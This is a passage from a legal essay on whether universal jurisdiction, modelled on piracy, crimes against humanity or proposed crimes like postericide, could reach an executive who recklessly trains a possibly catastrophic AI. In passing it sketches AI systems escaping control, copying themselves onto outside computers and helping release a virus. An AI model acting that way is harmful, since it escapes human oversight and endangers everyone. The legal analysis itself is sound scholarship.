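Modern courts have usually reasoned instead that piracy was so wicked that every state had the right to punish it. Israel's courts drew on the comparison with piracy in the Eichmann case, and American courts later did so in human rights cases. If this reasoning is correct, universal jurisdiction also covers genocide and anything else that is wicked enough. *The Piracy Analogy* mainly argues against this idea.

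Kontorovich's chief evidence is privateering. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, governments issued private captains "letters of marque", licences to capture foreign merchant ships, usually those of an enemy. Privateers did the same things as pirates. They chased down merchant ships, threatened the crews and took the cargo, and they could fire on ships that resisted. Licences were easy to get, since captains only had to post a bond and answer a few questions. The government usually kept about a tenth of the proceeds. During the American Revolutionary War, Congress issued 1,697 of these letters, and American privateers seized roughly 2,208 British ships.

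Other countries did not treat privateers as criminals, so a captured privateer eventually went home, while a pirate could be hanged. The difference sometimes depended on whether the official who signed a captain's licence had taken office by the date on it. Kontorovich infers that states cannot have thought robbery at sea exceptionally evil. A government cannot make genocide lawful by licensing it. He adds that lawyers defined piracy as robbery at sea, and that the law of nations left murder to local courts even though murder has always been considered worse than robbery. Judges did call piracy "heinous", but American judges have also used that word for jury tampering.

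Kontorovich considers the objection that a privateer's licence made a real moral difference, just as a state's permission separates war from murder. On this view, people may have thought pirates wicked precisely because they robbed without anyone's authority. He answers that people at the time saw through the distinction, and quotes a Virginia court of the 1790s that all but called privateering licensed piracy.

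It is also possible that states knew privateering was vile and tolerated it because it was useful. Kontorovich answers that such compromises do not last, and gives slavery as an example. This answer is weak because the Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries, about as long as privateering.

A better reply is that the history no longer matters much, because customary law depends on what states accept now. A court that misunderstood piracy could still have helped to create a valid rule about genocide if other states accepted it. Kontorovich seems to have come to agree. In 2004 he thought it remained to be seen whether states would tolerate universal jurisdiction over atrocities, but in *The Parochial Uses of Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) he calls it undeniable that custom covers some of them. This reply supports universal jurisdiction over genocide but not over reckless AI development,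 because states have not yet accepted any such rule for AI.

Kontorovich has won considerable agreement on the narrower historical point. Opinio Juris' *Theorising Universal Jurisdiction* (2019) concedes that equating robbery at sea with genocide "does not quite ring true". *Piracy and universal jurisdiction* argues from the history and from Article 105 that heinousness is not the basis of the piracy rule. Goodwin's *Universal jurisdiction and the pirate* goes further, arguing that the old reasons for the rule no longer make sense even for pirates. State B should therefore not rely on heinousness alone, and needs to show that the chief executive is more like a pirate than a privateer.

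### Seventeen prosecutions in twelve years

Nobody knows what share of torturers face trial, because torturers hide what they do. Pirate attacks are easier to count because shipping companies report many of them. Kontorovich and Art (2010) used these reports in *An Empirical Examination of Universal Jurisdiction for Piracy* to calculate how often an attack led to a prosecution by a state with no link to it.

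They counted 1,158 attacks and attempted attacks in international waters from 1998 to 2009, using records from the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, which they checked against reports from a shipping industry bureau and US naval intelligence. To find prosecutions, they went through reports of 2,661 incidents at sea, followed up those reported to the authorities, and searched the news and academic literature for cases they had missed. They counted each attack that led to criminal charges once, regardless of how many pirates were charged.

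They found 17 prosecutions for 1,158 attacks (1.47%) between 1998 and 2009. Four were for the 754 attacks between 1998 and 2007 (0.53%), and 13 were for the 404 attacks in 2008 and 2009 (3.22%), when warships from about twenty countries were patrolling off Somalia. Kenya brought 13 of the 17 cases, China two, and India and Yemen one each. In the Indian case, a Mumbai court convicted fifteen men of hijacking a Japanese-owned ship, the *Alondra Rainbow*, but a higher court acquitted them all in 2005 after the ship's master refused to identify them.

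The true rate is probably lower, because many failed attacks go unreported. A low rate would not matter if the countries directly affected were dealing with the pirates themselves, but Kontorovich and Art found local investigations of fewer than 150 of the 1,158 attacks. They admit their information on this is patchy. As a rough comparison, they cite Interpol data showing that police solved about 41% of robberies on average, though solving a crime is not the same as prosecuting it.

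Pirates are hard to catch, and navies off Somalia often released those they did catch, citing weak evidence and the cost of trials and imprisonment. In one case the Dutch navy had photographs taken by the victims but released the suspects because the European Union could not find a country willing to try them. Hamburg's chief prosecutor said that German courts should not act as "World Police" and would step in only where Germany had a particular interest.

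Kontorovich's 2019 article finds this attitude nearly everywhere. States that use universal jurisdiction over pirates usually have a stake in the case that the ordinary rules don't recognise. For instance, many shipowners register their vessels abroad to save money, so their own country is not the flag state when pirates attack. Universal jurisdiction lets that country prosecute anyway. This part of the piracy record helps State B most, because State B also has a serious interest, the survival of its people, but no accepted jurisdictional link based on it.

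The record gives less reason to expect that State B would go ahead. A state that tries a pirate bears the whole burden while every shipping nation shares the benefit, so each would like another to do it. The same is true of AI, although State B's share of the benefit would be much larger, because hundreds of thousands of its people might be expected to die. The burden would also be larger. Somali pirates were poor and powerless, and their government welcomed their arrest, yet about 97% of attacks at the height of international concern led to no such prosecution. The chief executive would have expensive lawyers and the backing of State A.

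### The laboratory in State A

The first explanation clearly does not apply to the company, because it rests on pirates acting on the high seas, and the company's data centre is in State A. This is true even if the finished system could spread beyond anybody's control. Similarly, a factory that poisons a river flowing through six countries is still in one of them, and that country's government can shut it down.

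In terms of authority, the company looks like a privateer, since State A registers it, taxes it and perhaps buys its products or subsidises its electricity. But a letter of marque authorised the seizing of ships, whereas an ordinary business licence doesn't authorise anyone to run a 5% risk of killing most people. If State A's parliament has never considered the matter, the company has less authorisation than a privateer had, which favours State B. Pirates were relatively safe to prosecute because no government was likely to stand up for them, but State A would surely stand up for one of its leading companies. If State A banned the project and the company carried on in secret, the chief executive would be much more like a pirate, but State A could then prosecute the case itself, so State B would have less reason to.

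The comparison works best for the danger to all countries. Pirates mostly robbed particular ships on particular routes, while an AI system that might kill most of humanity threatens every country directly. "Enemy of mankind" would describe the effect of such a project more accurately than it ever described that of piracy, although the chief executive bears nobody ill will. But a danger to everyone can't be enough by itself to give every state jurisdiction. Greenhouse gas emissions harm people in every country, and no rule lets a state with no other link try a foreign oil executive for them.

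Kontorovich's theory about proof does not help State B, since everyone knows where the company is and which state has jurisdiction. The theory would become relevant if developers used shell companies to hide their identities and rented computers under false names in several countries.

### A ship, a satellite and a collapsed state

The company might leave State A, and then the comparison could improve. The table shows which explanations would apply in each place.

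| Where the training happens | No state controls the place | No government stands behind it | It endangers every country | The responsible state is hard to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in State A | no | no | yes | no |
| Ship flying no flag | yes | largely | yes | possibly |
| Registered satellite | yes | no | yes | no |
| State with no working government | in practice, not in law | yes | yes | possibly |

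If the company moved its computers onto a ship, cancelled the ship's registration and trained the system on the high seas, the law of the sea convention would let any country's warship board it as a ship without nationality. Whether that country may also try the people aboard is disputed, though the United States prosecutes drug smugglers found on such ships. The chief executive and crew would keep their nationalities, so their home states could still apply their laws to them. Otherwise, the case would share most of the features that made piracy special.

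Training a dangerous AI system on a ship would still not be piracy. The ship is private and the company is acting for private ends, but training an AI system is not violence, detention or plunder, and nobody has attacked another ship. Most of the people in danger are on land, in their own countries. If the system later seized other ships, the developers would be guilty of facilitating piracy only if they had done so intentionally, and recklessness falls short of that. It is also unclear whether the definition of piracy covers failed attacks. A UN conference in 1958 rejected a British proposal to add attempts by 22 votes to 13, although Kontorovich and Art think the present wording appears to include them. Even if it does, a pirate who attempts a robbery intends to commit it, whereas the company's chief executive hopes that no harm will occur.

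An orbiting data centre is under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, much like a ship under the state whose flag it flies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but it preserves this jurisdiction and requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do there. Because a government has to approve the venture, the data centre's owner may be closer to a privateer than a company operating on the ground is. Even if "a place outside the jurisdiction of any State" could be read to include space, a pirate has to belong to the crew or passengers of a private ship or aircraft, and an uncrewed satellite has neither crew nor passengers.

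The case of a collapsed state comes closest to what Kontorovich would accept. At the end of *The Piracy Analogy*, he suggests a more modest universal jurisdiction over gangs and militias in places where government has broken down, such as Somalia in the early 1990s, and over terrorists without clear ties to any state. He sets two conditions: no state protects the offenders, and the victims come from so many countries that it is hard to say which should prosecute first. A laboratory protected by a militia would meet the first condition, and a threat to all of humanity arguably meets the second. But he was proposing new law and did not have AI in mind.

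Under existing law, a collapsed state keeps its land and coastal waters. Foreign navies could chase Somali pirates across the high seas, but had no right under the law of piracy to follow them into Somalia's territorial waters. In June 2008 the UN Security Council authorised them to do so if Somalia's weak transitional government agreed, and in December it extended the permission to operations in Somalia itself. Indonesia, which has its own piracy problem and guards its sovereignty closely, insisted on a clause saying that the first resolution created no new customary rule. Kenyan officials told Roach that even with these resolutions they could try pirates caught in Somali waters only if the attack had taken place farther out to sea. Piracy law would not have covered a reckless AI project on Somali soil.

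## Whether building dangerous AI fits genocide or crimes against humanity

A person can commit genocide or a crime against humanity from an office in State A, whereas piracy has to take place at sea. Both crimes are already on the customary list, and most lawyers think every state may try them. If the chief executive's project fitted either definition, State B could therefore bring charges without a new rule. But neither definition depends mainly on the number of deaths, so the project would not fit merely because it might kill more people than every genocide in history combined.

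The usual modern definitions of genocide and crimes against humanity come from the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (current text in International Criminal Court, 2021). State B's judges would apply their own country's law, but many countries have copied the statute's wording. The statute uses the same definition of genocide as the 1948 Genocide Convention.

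### Is humanity a protected group?

Genocide can take five forms: killing members of a group, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions meant to destroy them, preventing births among them, or transferring their children to another group. The offender must act with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

The Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity is none of these. In 1946 the UN General Assembly had described genocide as the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups", but the states that negotiated the convention deliberately left out political and other groups. In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda suggested that the convention protects any stable and permanent group that people join by birth. The human species would meet that test more easily than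 any nation does, but later courts have mostly kept to the four listed groups.

A prosecutor could reply that killing everyone would destroy every listed group, so anyone who means to kill all human beings also means to kill all Sikhs. But genocide requires an intent to destroy a group "as such", which courts generally take to mean that the offender targets people because they belong to the group. Somebody who wanted to end the human race would not care which of the victims were Sikhs. This is one reason some writers want a separate crime of omnicide. A court could still decide that an intent to destroy humanity includes an intent to destroy each group within it, but that would not help State B, because the chief executive does not want anyone to die.

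The executive's disregard of the staff's estimate would not by itself prove genocidal intent. Some governments proposed a similar inference when the International Court of Justice (1996) gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. They argued that anyone who used such a weapon while ignoring its well-known effects must have intended to destroy the groups it killed. The court answered that the ban on genocide would be relevant only if the user had that intent towards a group as such, which would depend on the circumstances of each case. Running a 5% risk of catastrophe is weaker evidence of genocidal intent than dropping a nuclear bomb on a city.

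The law of genocide can apply to AI developers in a different sort of case, such as when a developer builds a system to find and kill the members of an ethnic minority. That developer has the required intent, even if the system is not especially advanced.

### An attack on a civilian population

Crimes against humanity look more promising for State B, because the victims need not belong to any particular group and the offender need not want to destroy one. The Rome Statute lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, extermination, enslavement and torture. Any of them is a crime against humanity when someone commits it as part of a "widespread or systematic attack directed against any civilian population", knowing of the attack.

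Extermination is the listed act closest to what the company in State A risks causing. The statute's definition includes depriving people of food or medicine, if the offender calculates that this will destroy part of a population. A runaway AI system that took over farmland or power grids might well create such conditions. But the chief executive has made no such calculation, and nobody has died when the plane lands in State B. None of the eleven listed acts consists of training an AI system or simply creating a danger.

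There is also no attack for the chief executive to take part in until somebody commits the listed acts. An attack requires a course of conduct in which people commit those acts many times, though it does not require soldiers or weapons.

If the catastrophe happened, it would clearly be widespread, and most of its victims would be civilians. But for a crime against humanity, the attack would also have to be "directed against" them, which suggests a target rather than the victims of an accident. After gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, Indian courts eventually convicted seven managers of causing death by negligence, and prosecutors did not treat the leak as an attack on the city.

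The attack must also follow a state or organisational policy. Judges disagree about which organisations count. In a 2010 decision on Kenya, two of the three International Criminal Court judges asked whether a group was capable of acts that infringe basic human values, while the third thought that it had to resemble a state. A large AI company might pass the majority's test, but the policy must be to commit the attack, and the company's policy is to build and sell a product. A prosecutor also cannot rely on State A's failure to ban the project, because the court's *Elements of Crimes*, a companion document to the statute, rules out inferring a policy solely from a government's inaction. State B might avoid the policy requirement by following the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held in 2002 that customary law does not require a policy, but it would still have to prove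 an attack.

Finally, the accused must know of the attack. The chief executive knows that a disaster is possible, which is different from knowing that an attack is under way.

### A 5% risk under Article 30

Suppose State B waits, and the system kills 200,000 people before engineers shut it down. The death toll is now large enough for a charge of extermination, and the dispute is now about the chief executive's state of mind.

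Under the general rule in Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person is guilty only if they act with intent and knowledge, unless the statute provides otherwise. Somebody intends a consequence, such as a death, if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness does not meet this test, because a reckless person knows only that the consequence may occur.

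The court's judges disagreed about this at first. In 2007, judges considered the charges against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader later convicted of recruiting and using child soldiers. They thought that Article 30 also covered a person who foresees that a crime may result and accepts it (*dolus eventualis*). If the risk was low, they required proof that the suspect had clearly accepted the outcome. Other judges rejected this wider reading in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician charged over his troops' crimes in the Central African Republic, and the judges at Lubanga's trial rejected it in 2012. According to *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026), the court now generally requires a high degree of certainty about the criminal result. In cases about people who carry out a common plan, it asks whether the plan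 was "virtually certain" to lead to a crime.

A 5% risk is far below virtual certainty, and a 60% risk would probably fall short too. The chief executive would have the required intent only if they believed that catastrophe was virtually certain to follow. Some critics believe this about superintelligence, but Article 30 concerns the accused's own beliefs. Somewhat perversely, a developer who agreed with those critics and went ahead anyway would be easier to convict than an optimist who built the same system.

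The rule also works poorly when many people take the same kind of risk. If 90 companies each ran an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 99% (1 − 0.95^90). Yet each chief executive could truthfully say that their own project would probably turn out well. As rivals, they would have no common plan for which a court could hold them jointly responsible.

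The size of the harm does not change what Article 30 means, but it is a good reason for states to write a different rule, as the proposals for crimes of recklessness would have them do. Critics can fairly object that the current rule ignores the size of the harm. A 5% chance of killing more than half of eight billion people amounts to over 200 million expected deaths, and the states that wrote Article 30 were thinking of militia leaders and generals. But these convictions carry the heaviest stigma in law, and the states had reason to reserve them for people who meant to do terrible things or knew that they would happen.

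International law accepts recklessness for some war crimes. Coco imagines a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The weapon destroys a school. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so the general could be guilty under its approach. But a war crime requires an armed conflict, and the company in State A is training its system in peacetime. State B's own courts would not have to follow Article 30, and customary law may require prosecutors to prove less on some points. Prosecutors might then have to prove less about the chief executive's state of mind, but a crime against humanity would still require an attack on a civilian population.

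### Attempt and complicity

Attempt, the charge a prosecutor would naturally consider when nobody has died, does not fit a chief executive whose AI system harms nobody, because that is the outcome they wanted. Under Article 25 of the statute, a person attempts a crime by taking a substantial step towards it, if the crime then fails to occur "because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions". A gunman who misses is guilty because he wanted to hit his target. The same article lets the court punish people who directly and publicly incite genocide, even if nobody acts on it, but they too want the killing to happen.

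Complicity has a different problem, because it requires someone else to have committed a crime. If a fully autonomous system did the killing, the only possible "someone else" would be the system. Coco points out that the law does not treat an AI system as a person able to form a criminal intention, so there would be no crime for the developer to assist or encourage. The statute also covers people who commit a crime "through another person". Coco thinks this does not fit either, because an AI system is an instrument. Someone who uses it to kill commits the crime directly and must have the intent that the crime requires.

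The rule on superiors does not fit the chief executive. A civilian superior can be guilty if they "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" that their subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so. The chief executive disregarded the staff's estimate of what the AI system might do, but an AI system is not a subordinate in the legal sense, and the staff themselves have committed no crime by training it.

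One doctrine does punish people for risks they took. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 1999 that people who join a criminal plan are each responsible for further crimes that were a natural and foreseeable consequence of it. Militiamen who agree to expel villagers by force may therefore be guilty of killings they never agreed to. Some scholars have suggested applying this doctrine to AI developers. But it requires an initial criminal plan, and training the system is legal in State A. The International Criminal Court does not use the doctrine, and a Cambodian war crimes court doubted in 2010 that it was customary law. Coco is not persuaded that it could apply where a machine alone carries out the unplanned act.

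The chief executive might instead sell State A's security service a system for locating members of an ethnic minority, after officials explain that they intend to round up and kill these people. The system is ordinary, and there is no chance that it will escape anyone's control. When the killings begin, human beings are committing murder as part of a widespread attack, under a state policy, and the chief executive knew what the system was for. Article 25 covers a person who intentionally contributes to a group's crime "in the knowledge of the intention of the group", and Coco thinks a technology supplier of this kind may fall within it. There is precedent for convicting suppliers. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and he knew the SS was using it to kill people.

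State B could probably try this supplier today because the supplier knew of a planned crime, whereas the developer knew only that an accident was possible. This is so even though the supplier's product endangers far fewer people than the system with a 5% chance of killing most of humanity.

Cases in between are harder. Coco describes an intelligence officer who oversees the development of a surveillance system, aware that it picks people out by religion and ethnicity and that others could misuse it. The government later uses it for mass detentions. Whether the officer is guilty of aiding the crime depends on which law applies. The Rome Statute requires that a helper act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, but international tribunals applying customary law have accepted knowledge as sufficient.

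### Building nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are an awkward precedent for the argument that endangering humanity is already a crime. Engineers design them to kill, and the International Court of Justice accepted that they could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem. If building them is not an international crime, it is hard to see how existing law could criminalise building a dangerous commercial product.

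The General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice only whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) records that the judges found, by eleven to three, no comprehensive and universal ban on threat or use. They split seven to seven on the conclusion that threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, which left open whether it might be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake. The president's casting vote carried that conclusion. Three of the seven judges who opposed it had voted that a universal ban already existed, so ten of the fourteen seem to have thought that using nuclear weapons was at least generally unlawful.

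The case against building nuclear weapons is much weaker. The court observed that a weapon becomes illegal through a prohibition, not through a lack of permission. States had banned biological and chemical weapons by specific treaties, but the court found no equivalent for nuclear weapons. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, it had said that no rules limit a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. Some governments quoted this remark in 1996 to defend the use of nuclear weapons. Others replied that it concerned only the possession of weapons, which largely concedes that it applies to possession. The court did say that possessing nuclear weapons may suggest a readiness to use them, but whether that is an unlawful threat depends on the use a state has in mind.

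A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. No international court has tried anyone for building a nuclear weapon.

There have been calls to change this. In *CCPR General Comment No. 14* (1984), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that making, testing, possessing, deploying or using nuclear weapons "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity". The Committee's comments on the treaty carry weight but do not bind states. This one is the nearest thing to a precedent for State B, because it would treat merely making something as a crime against humanity. But the words "should be" make it a proposal, and governments did not take it up.

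The committee returned to the subject in a new comment in 2018. *Human Rights Versus Nuclear Weapons* (2021), by LCNP, a group of lawyers who oppose nuclear arms, reports that the comment found the threat or use of these weapons incompatible with the right to life. According to Sanders-Zakre's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed states objected that weapons of mass destruction were outside the treaty's scope.

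Political support for a ban does not make it law. Every year, a large majority in the General Assembly called for a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice took these resolutions as evidence that many states wanted a ban, but it could not find a customary rule while other states still relied on nuclear deterrence. Campaigners against dangerous AI have much less political support than that.

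State B could point out that a bomb stays in its silo until somebody decides to launch it, whereas an AI system might escape control during training without anyone deciding to harm people. In that respect, training the system is more like a weapons test that might go badly wrong. The judges also hesitated because a state might need nuclear weapons to survive, and a company cannot make that argument. State A might make it on the company's behalf, however, by arguing that falling behind a rival in AI would threaten its survival. The chief executive's intentions also compare favourably with those of people who design nuclear weapons, who mean them to be capable of killing millions.

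### No punishment without prior law

The principle of legality (*nullum crimen sine lege*) prevents a court from stretching the definition of crimes against humanity to cover the project. It rules out retroactive punishment and limits how far judges may extend an existing crime. Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, judges must construe a crime strictly, may not extend it by analogy, and must resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Human rights treaties also forbid retroactive punishment in national courts.

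This rule is a particular problem for State B, because its whole case is an analogy. A judge may not convict the chief executive by analogy, although governments may use one as a reason to pass a law or sign a treaty.

State B's prosecutor could cite Nuremberg, where the judges convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war although no earlier treaty had made individuals punishable for it. The judges reasoned that people who attacked their neighbours in breach of treaties must have known that they were doing wrong. The prosecutor could say the same of somebody who risks the survival of the human race. But treaties had outlawed the German leaders' wars, and no treaty outlaws what the company is doing. A developer could also know that excessive risks are wrong without knowing which risks are excessive. If a 5% risk is criminal, it is unclear whether a 1% or 0.1% risk is too, and whether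 government approval matters.

State B's parliament could try to get around the problem by redefining crimes against humanity to include reckless AI development. That would give developers fair warning for the future, but it would not oblige other states to accept State B's jurisdiction, because customary international law permits universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity only as states generally understand them.

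### What State A may owe the rest of the world

Whether or not the chief executive has committed a crime, State A may be breaking international law by allowing the project. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate the risk of extinction from AI.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues contend that the principle has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and that it requires states to act rather than merely allowing them to. They rely on a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the UN's law of the sea tribunal held that states must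 take precautions over the contractors they sponsor, even when the evidence is insufficient, if there are "plausible indications of potential risks".

They also consider the right to life, which requires states to protect people as well as not to kill them. The Human Rights Committee has extended this duty to reasonably foreseeable threats, whether or not anyone dies. In 2022 it considered the danger to Torres Strait Islanders from sea level rise 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste tip and a reservoir near people's homes. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm that starts on its territory and injures people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a state must license and supervise AI development, including development by private companies.

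The first half of this argument is weaker. Druzin and colleagues concede that the precise meaning of the precautionary principle is unclear, and they cite a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 found no authoritative ruling that the principle was general or customary law. They want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, but admit that this reading lacks sufficient international support. The cases on the right to life are better evidence, though they mostly concerned hazards that engineers and scientists understood, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. This objection is much less serious in the hypothetical case, because the company's own staff have put the risk at 5%, and if State A knows of that estimate, it can hardly call the threat unforeseeable.

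Even if State A does have the duty, it could choose how to carry it out, and might set up a licensing system that approved the project. The duty would also fall on State A alone, since Druzin and colleagues accept that human rights law does not yet bind private companies directly. In 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take a precautionary approach to greenhouse gas emissions, but nobody took this to mean that the directors of coal companies had committed international crimes.

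Druzin and colleagues come closest to criminal law in discussing what should follow a disaster that humanity survives. They argue that the state would have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible, and that developers who went ahead despite a grave risk should bear heightened responsibility. The European court's case about the waste tip, where a methane explosion killed 39 people near Istanbul, supports this. The court held that a state may violate the right to life by failing to prosecute officials who knowingly left people in danger. But this duty requires State A to use its own criminal law, normally after people have died, and does not give State B a crime to charge someone with at the airport.

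The argument still brings the project a little closer to being an international crime. On Heller's account, an act is an international crime only if international law obliges every state to criminalize it. If Druzin and colleagues are right, State A must already regulate the project. To call the project an international crime, State B would also need a rule obliging every state, including State A, to criminalize it.

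## Proposals for a crime of endangering humanity

The existing crimes do not cover the chief executive's conduct because they require, for example, an attack on civilians or an intention to destroy a group, and running a 5% risk is neither. Since 2002, lawyers and philosophers have proposed new crimes that would protect humanity as a whole, some of which require no wish to harm anyone. State B's statute has to define the reckless development of catastrophic AI, and its parliament could borrow wording from these proposals.

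### Postericide

The proposal closest to State B's statute is postericide, which the political theorist McKinnon (2017) defines in *Endangering Humanity* as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She has in mind both environmental catastrophes, such as global warming and nuclear winter, which scientists understand fairly well, and technological catastrophes, which they know much less about. She lists AI in the second group, along with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and physics experiments that go badly wrong.

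Both of her worked examples concern the climate. In one, a narcissistic American president leaves the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world warms by 7°C. In the other, a fossil fuel company cools the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, then collapses in a financial crash, and temperatures shoot up. Applying postericide to AI therefore extends her argument, though her list gives grounds for doing so.

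In McKinnon's account, humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that can quickly deplete or wipe out the world's population. A person commits postericide by creating such a mechanism or making an existing one worse. McKinnon points out that population size alone does not determine whether people are near extinction, since a tiny population might be quite safe if a benign AI managed its reproduction, while eight billion people would be near extinction if an experiment were going to destroy the Earth tomorrow.

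McKinnon chooses near extinction over total extinction because its victims are of a kind that criminal law already recognises. Philosophers disagree about why total extinction would be bad. Derek Parfit stressed the future experiences and knowledge that the world would lose, while Samuel Scheffler argued that people value their present projects partly because they expect others to live after them. McKinnon doubts that international criminal law protects such things, but it does protect people's basic security, which an extinction mechanism would destroy for everyone living through it. This helps State B's prosecutor, who would not have to prove anything about the value of unborn generations.

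The model for the offence is drunk driving. A drunk driver is guilty even if they get home without hitting anyone, and the prosecutor does not have to show that the journey was dangerous. The law forbids a type of conduct, driving with a blood alcohol level above a set limit. Officials set the limit by looking at how often drivers at various levels kill people and deciding how much risk is acceptable. In a postericide trial, the prosecutor would similarly have to show that the accused's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism.

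This part of the model is hard to apply to AI. Officials can consult records of thousands of fatal crashes, but there are no records of AI systems causing human extinction, and there never could be. Lawmakers would have to define the forbidden type by something they can measure, such as a system's capabilities or its results in safety tests, and they would still have to judge how those measurements relate to extinction.

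McKinnon accepts either intention or recklessness as the mental element. She follows the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who distinguishes attacking people from endangering them. Including recklessness makes sense because few people set out to cause disasters on this scale. Gillett similarly says in *Human, all too human* that environmental damage typically results from a lack of due regard rather than malice.

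But McKinnon's account of recklessness is strict, because she describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. On a literal reading, the chief executive would be innocent if they sincerely thought the benefits made a 5% risk permissible. So would anyone else who thought the risk from their own project was permissible. Under the more usual definition, the accused must know of the risk, but the court decides whether it was justified. State B would do better to use the usual definition.

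McKinnon also says that international criminal law has no precedent for crimes of endangerment, and that all its offences require intention. Both claims are slightly too strong. The ecocide proposal points out that a commander commits a war crime by launching an attack knowing that it will do excessive environmental damage, whether or not the damage follows. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. But these precedents concern wartime attacks, and a peacetime crime of recklessly endangering humanity would be new.

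### Acting without a precise probability

McKinnon does not think that a court would need an exact figure for the risk. She relies on the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people should ignore questions of probability, beyond some minimal level, when three conditions hold:

- The possible loss is massive.
- The loss is significantly likely, because people understand the mechanism that would cause it and the conditions for that mechanism are accumulating.
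- Prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other important demands on people's resources.

AI plainly meets the condition about massive loss. It is harder to show that AI meets the condition about likelihood, because McKinnon herself puts AI among the dangers that people understand poorly. Benthall (2026) raises a similar objection in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. He treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. The exposure is clear enough, since it includes every human life, but he thinks "AI" is too imprecise a term to identify a hazard.

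A prosecutor could answer by naming a particular mechanism, such as a system copying itself to computers its developers do not control and then helping to design and release a virus. Engineers can test for some of the abilities this would require, so they could see the conditions for it developing. But the prosecutor would need expert evidence about the system in the case, not just general worries about AI.

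McKinnon does not discuss the burdens of prevention, which for AI would include any benefits lost through delay. She also leaves open how a court should attribute a company's conduct to individuals, what excuses it should accept and how it should punish the guilty. She acknowledges that the new crime might be a mistake in practice. It could further weaken a fragile legal system, and it could lead the people responsible to hide what they are doing, which might make extinction more likely. Secrecy is a serious worry with AI because outsiders depend heavily on companies to disclose what they are building.

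In a later interview, The New Institute's *What is hope to you?*, McKinnon plays down prosecutions. Most architects of genocide never stand trial, but the concept of genocide has entered people's moral thinking, and she hopes postericide could too. That would be valuable, but State B wants more than that from the arrest at the airport.

### Omnicide, altered embryos and ecocide

Advocates of a treaty against omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, argue that technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses may soon allow many governments, groups or even individuals to destroy humanity on their own. The crime would apply to somebody who ordered an AI system to kill everyone. It would have to cover attempts, because nobody would be left to prosecute a successful one.

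In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) called human cloning and inheritable genetic changes "crimes against humanity of a unique sort" because these techniques could alter the species itself and so undermine human rights, which depend on people's common humanity. They acknowledged that the law did not yet recognise any such crime. Their draft treaty would require states to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned or genetically altered embryo, and they wanted both acts to become international crimes.

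Annas and colleagues argued that people who want to do something potentially lethal should have to prove that it is more likely to help than to harm. They thought the only way to put the burden on these people is to ban the activity until they persuade lawmakers to change the law. The ban would have to be international, since scientists can move between countries. Courts would not have to estimate any risks. Annas and colleagues also argued that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humanity, and that only a body representing everyone should decide. A similar argument applies rather well to a company that takes a 5% risk of killing everyone.

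The ban on human cloning that Annas and colleagues proposed faced less opposition than an AI ban would. In 2002 nearly every scientist with an opinion thought human cloning unsafe, and Annas and colleagues knew of only two who publicly advocated it. AI development has many distinguished defenders and the support of a large industry. It is also much easier to tell whether somebody has implanted a cloned embryo than whether an AI system is catastrophic.

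The most carefully drafted model is ecocide. In the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021), a panel of twelve lawyers, including Charles Jalloh, proposed adding the crime to the International Criminal Court's statute. The panel defined ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" committed with "knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" of environmental damage that is severe and either widespread or long-term.

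An act is "wanton" if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be "clearly excessive" relative to the expected social and economic benefits. The panel added this requirement because housing and transport projects can do severe environmental damage and still be worthwhile. "Unlawful" covers breaches of national as well as international law. State A permits the company's project, so State B's prosecutor would have to show that the project was wanton.

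As with postericide, no damage has to occur. Mackintosh, who was one of the panel's deputy chairs, explains in *200 Words to Save the Planet* that this would help prosecutors, who would not have to prove that the damage would have been avoided if the accused had acted differently.

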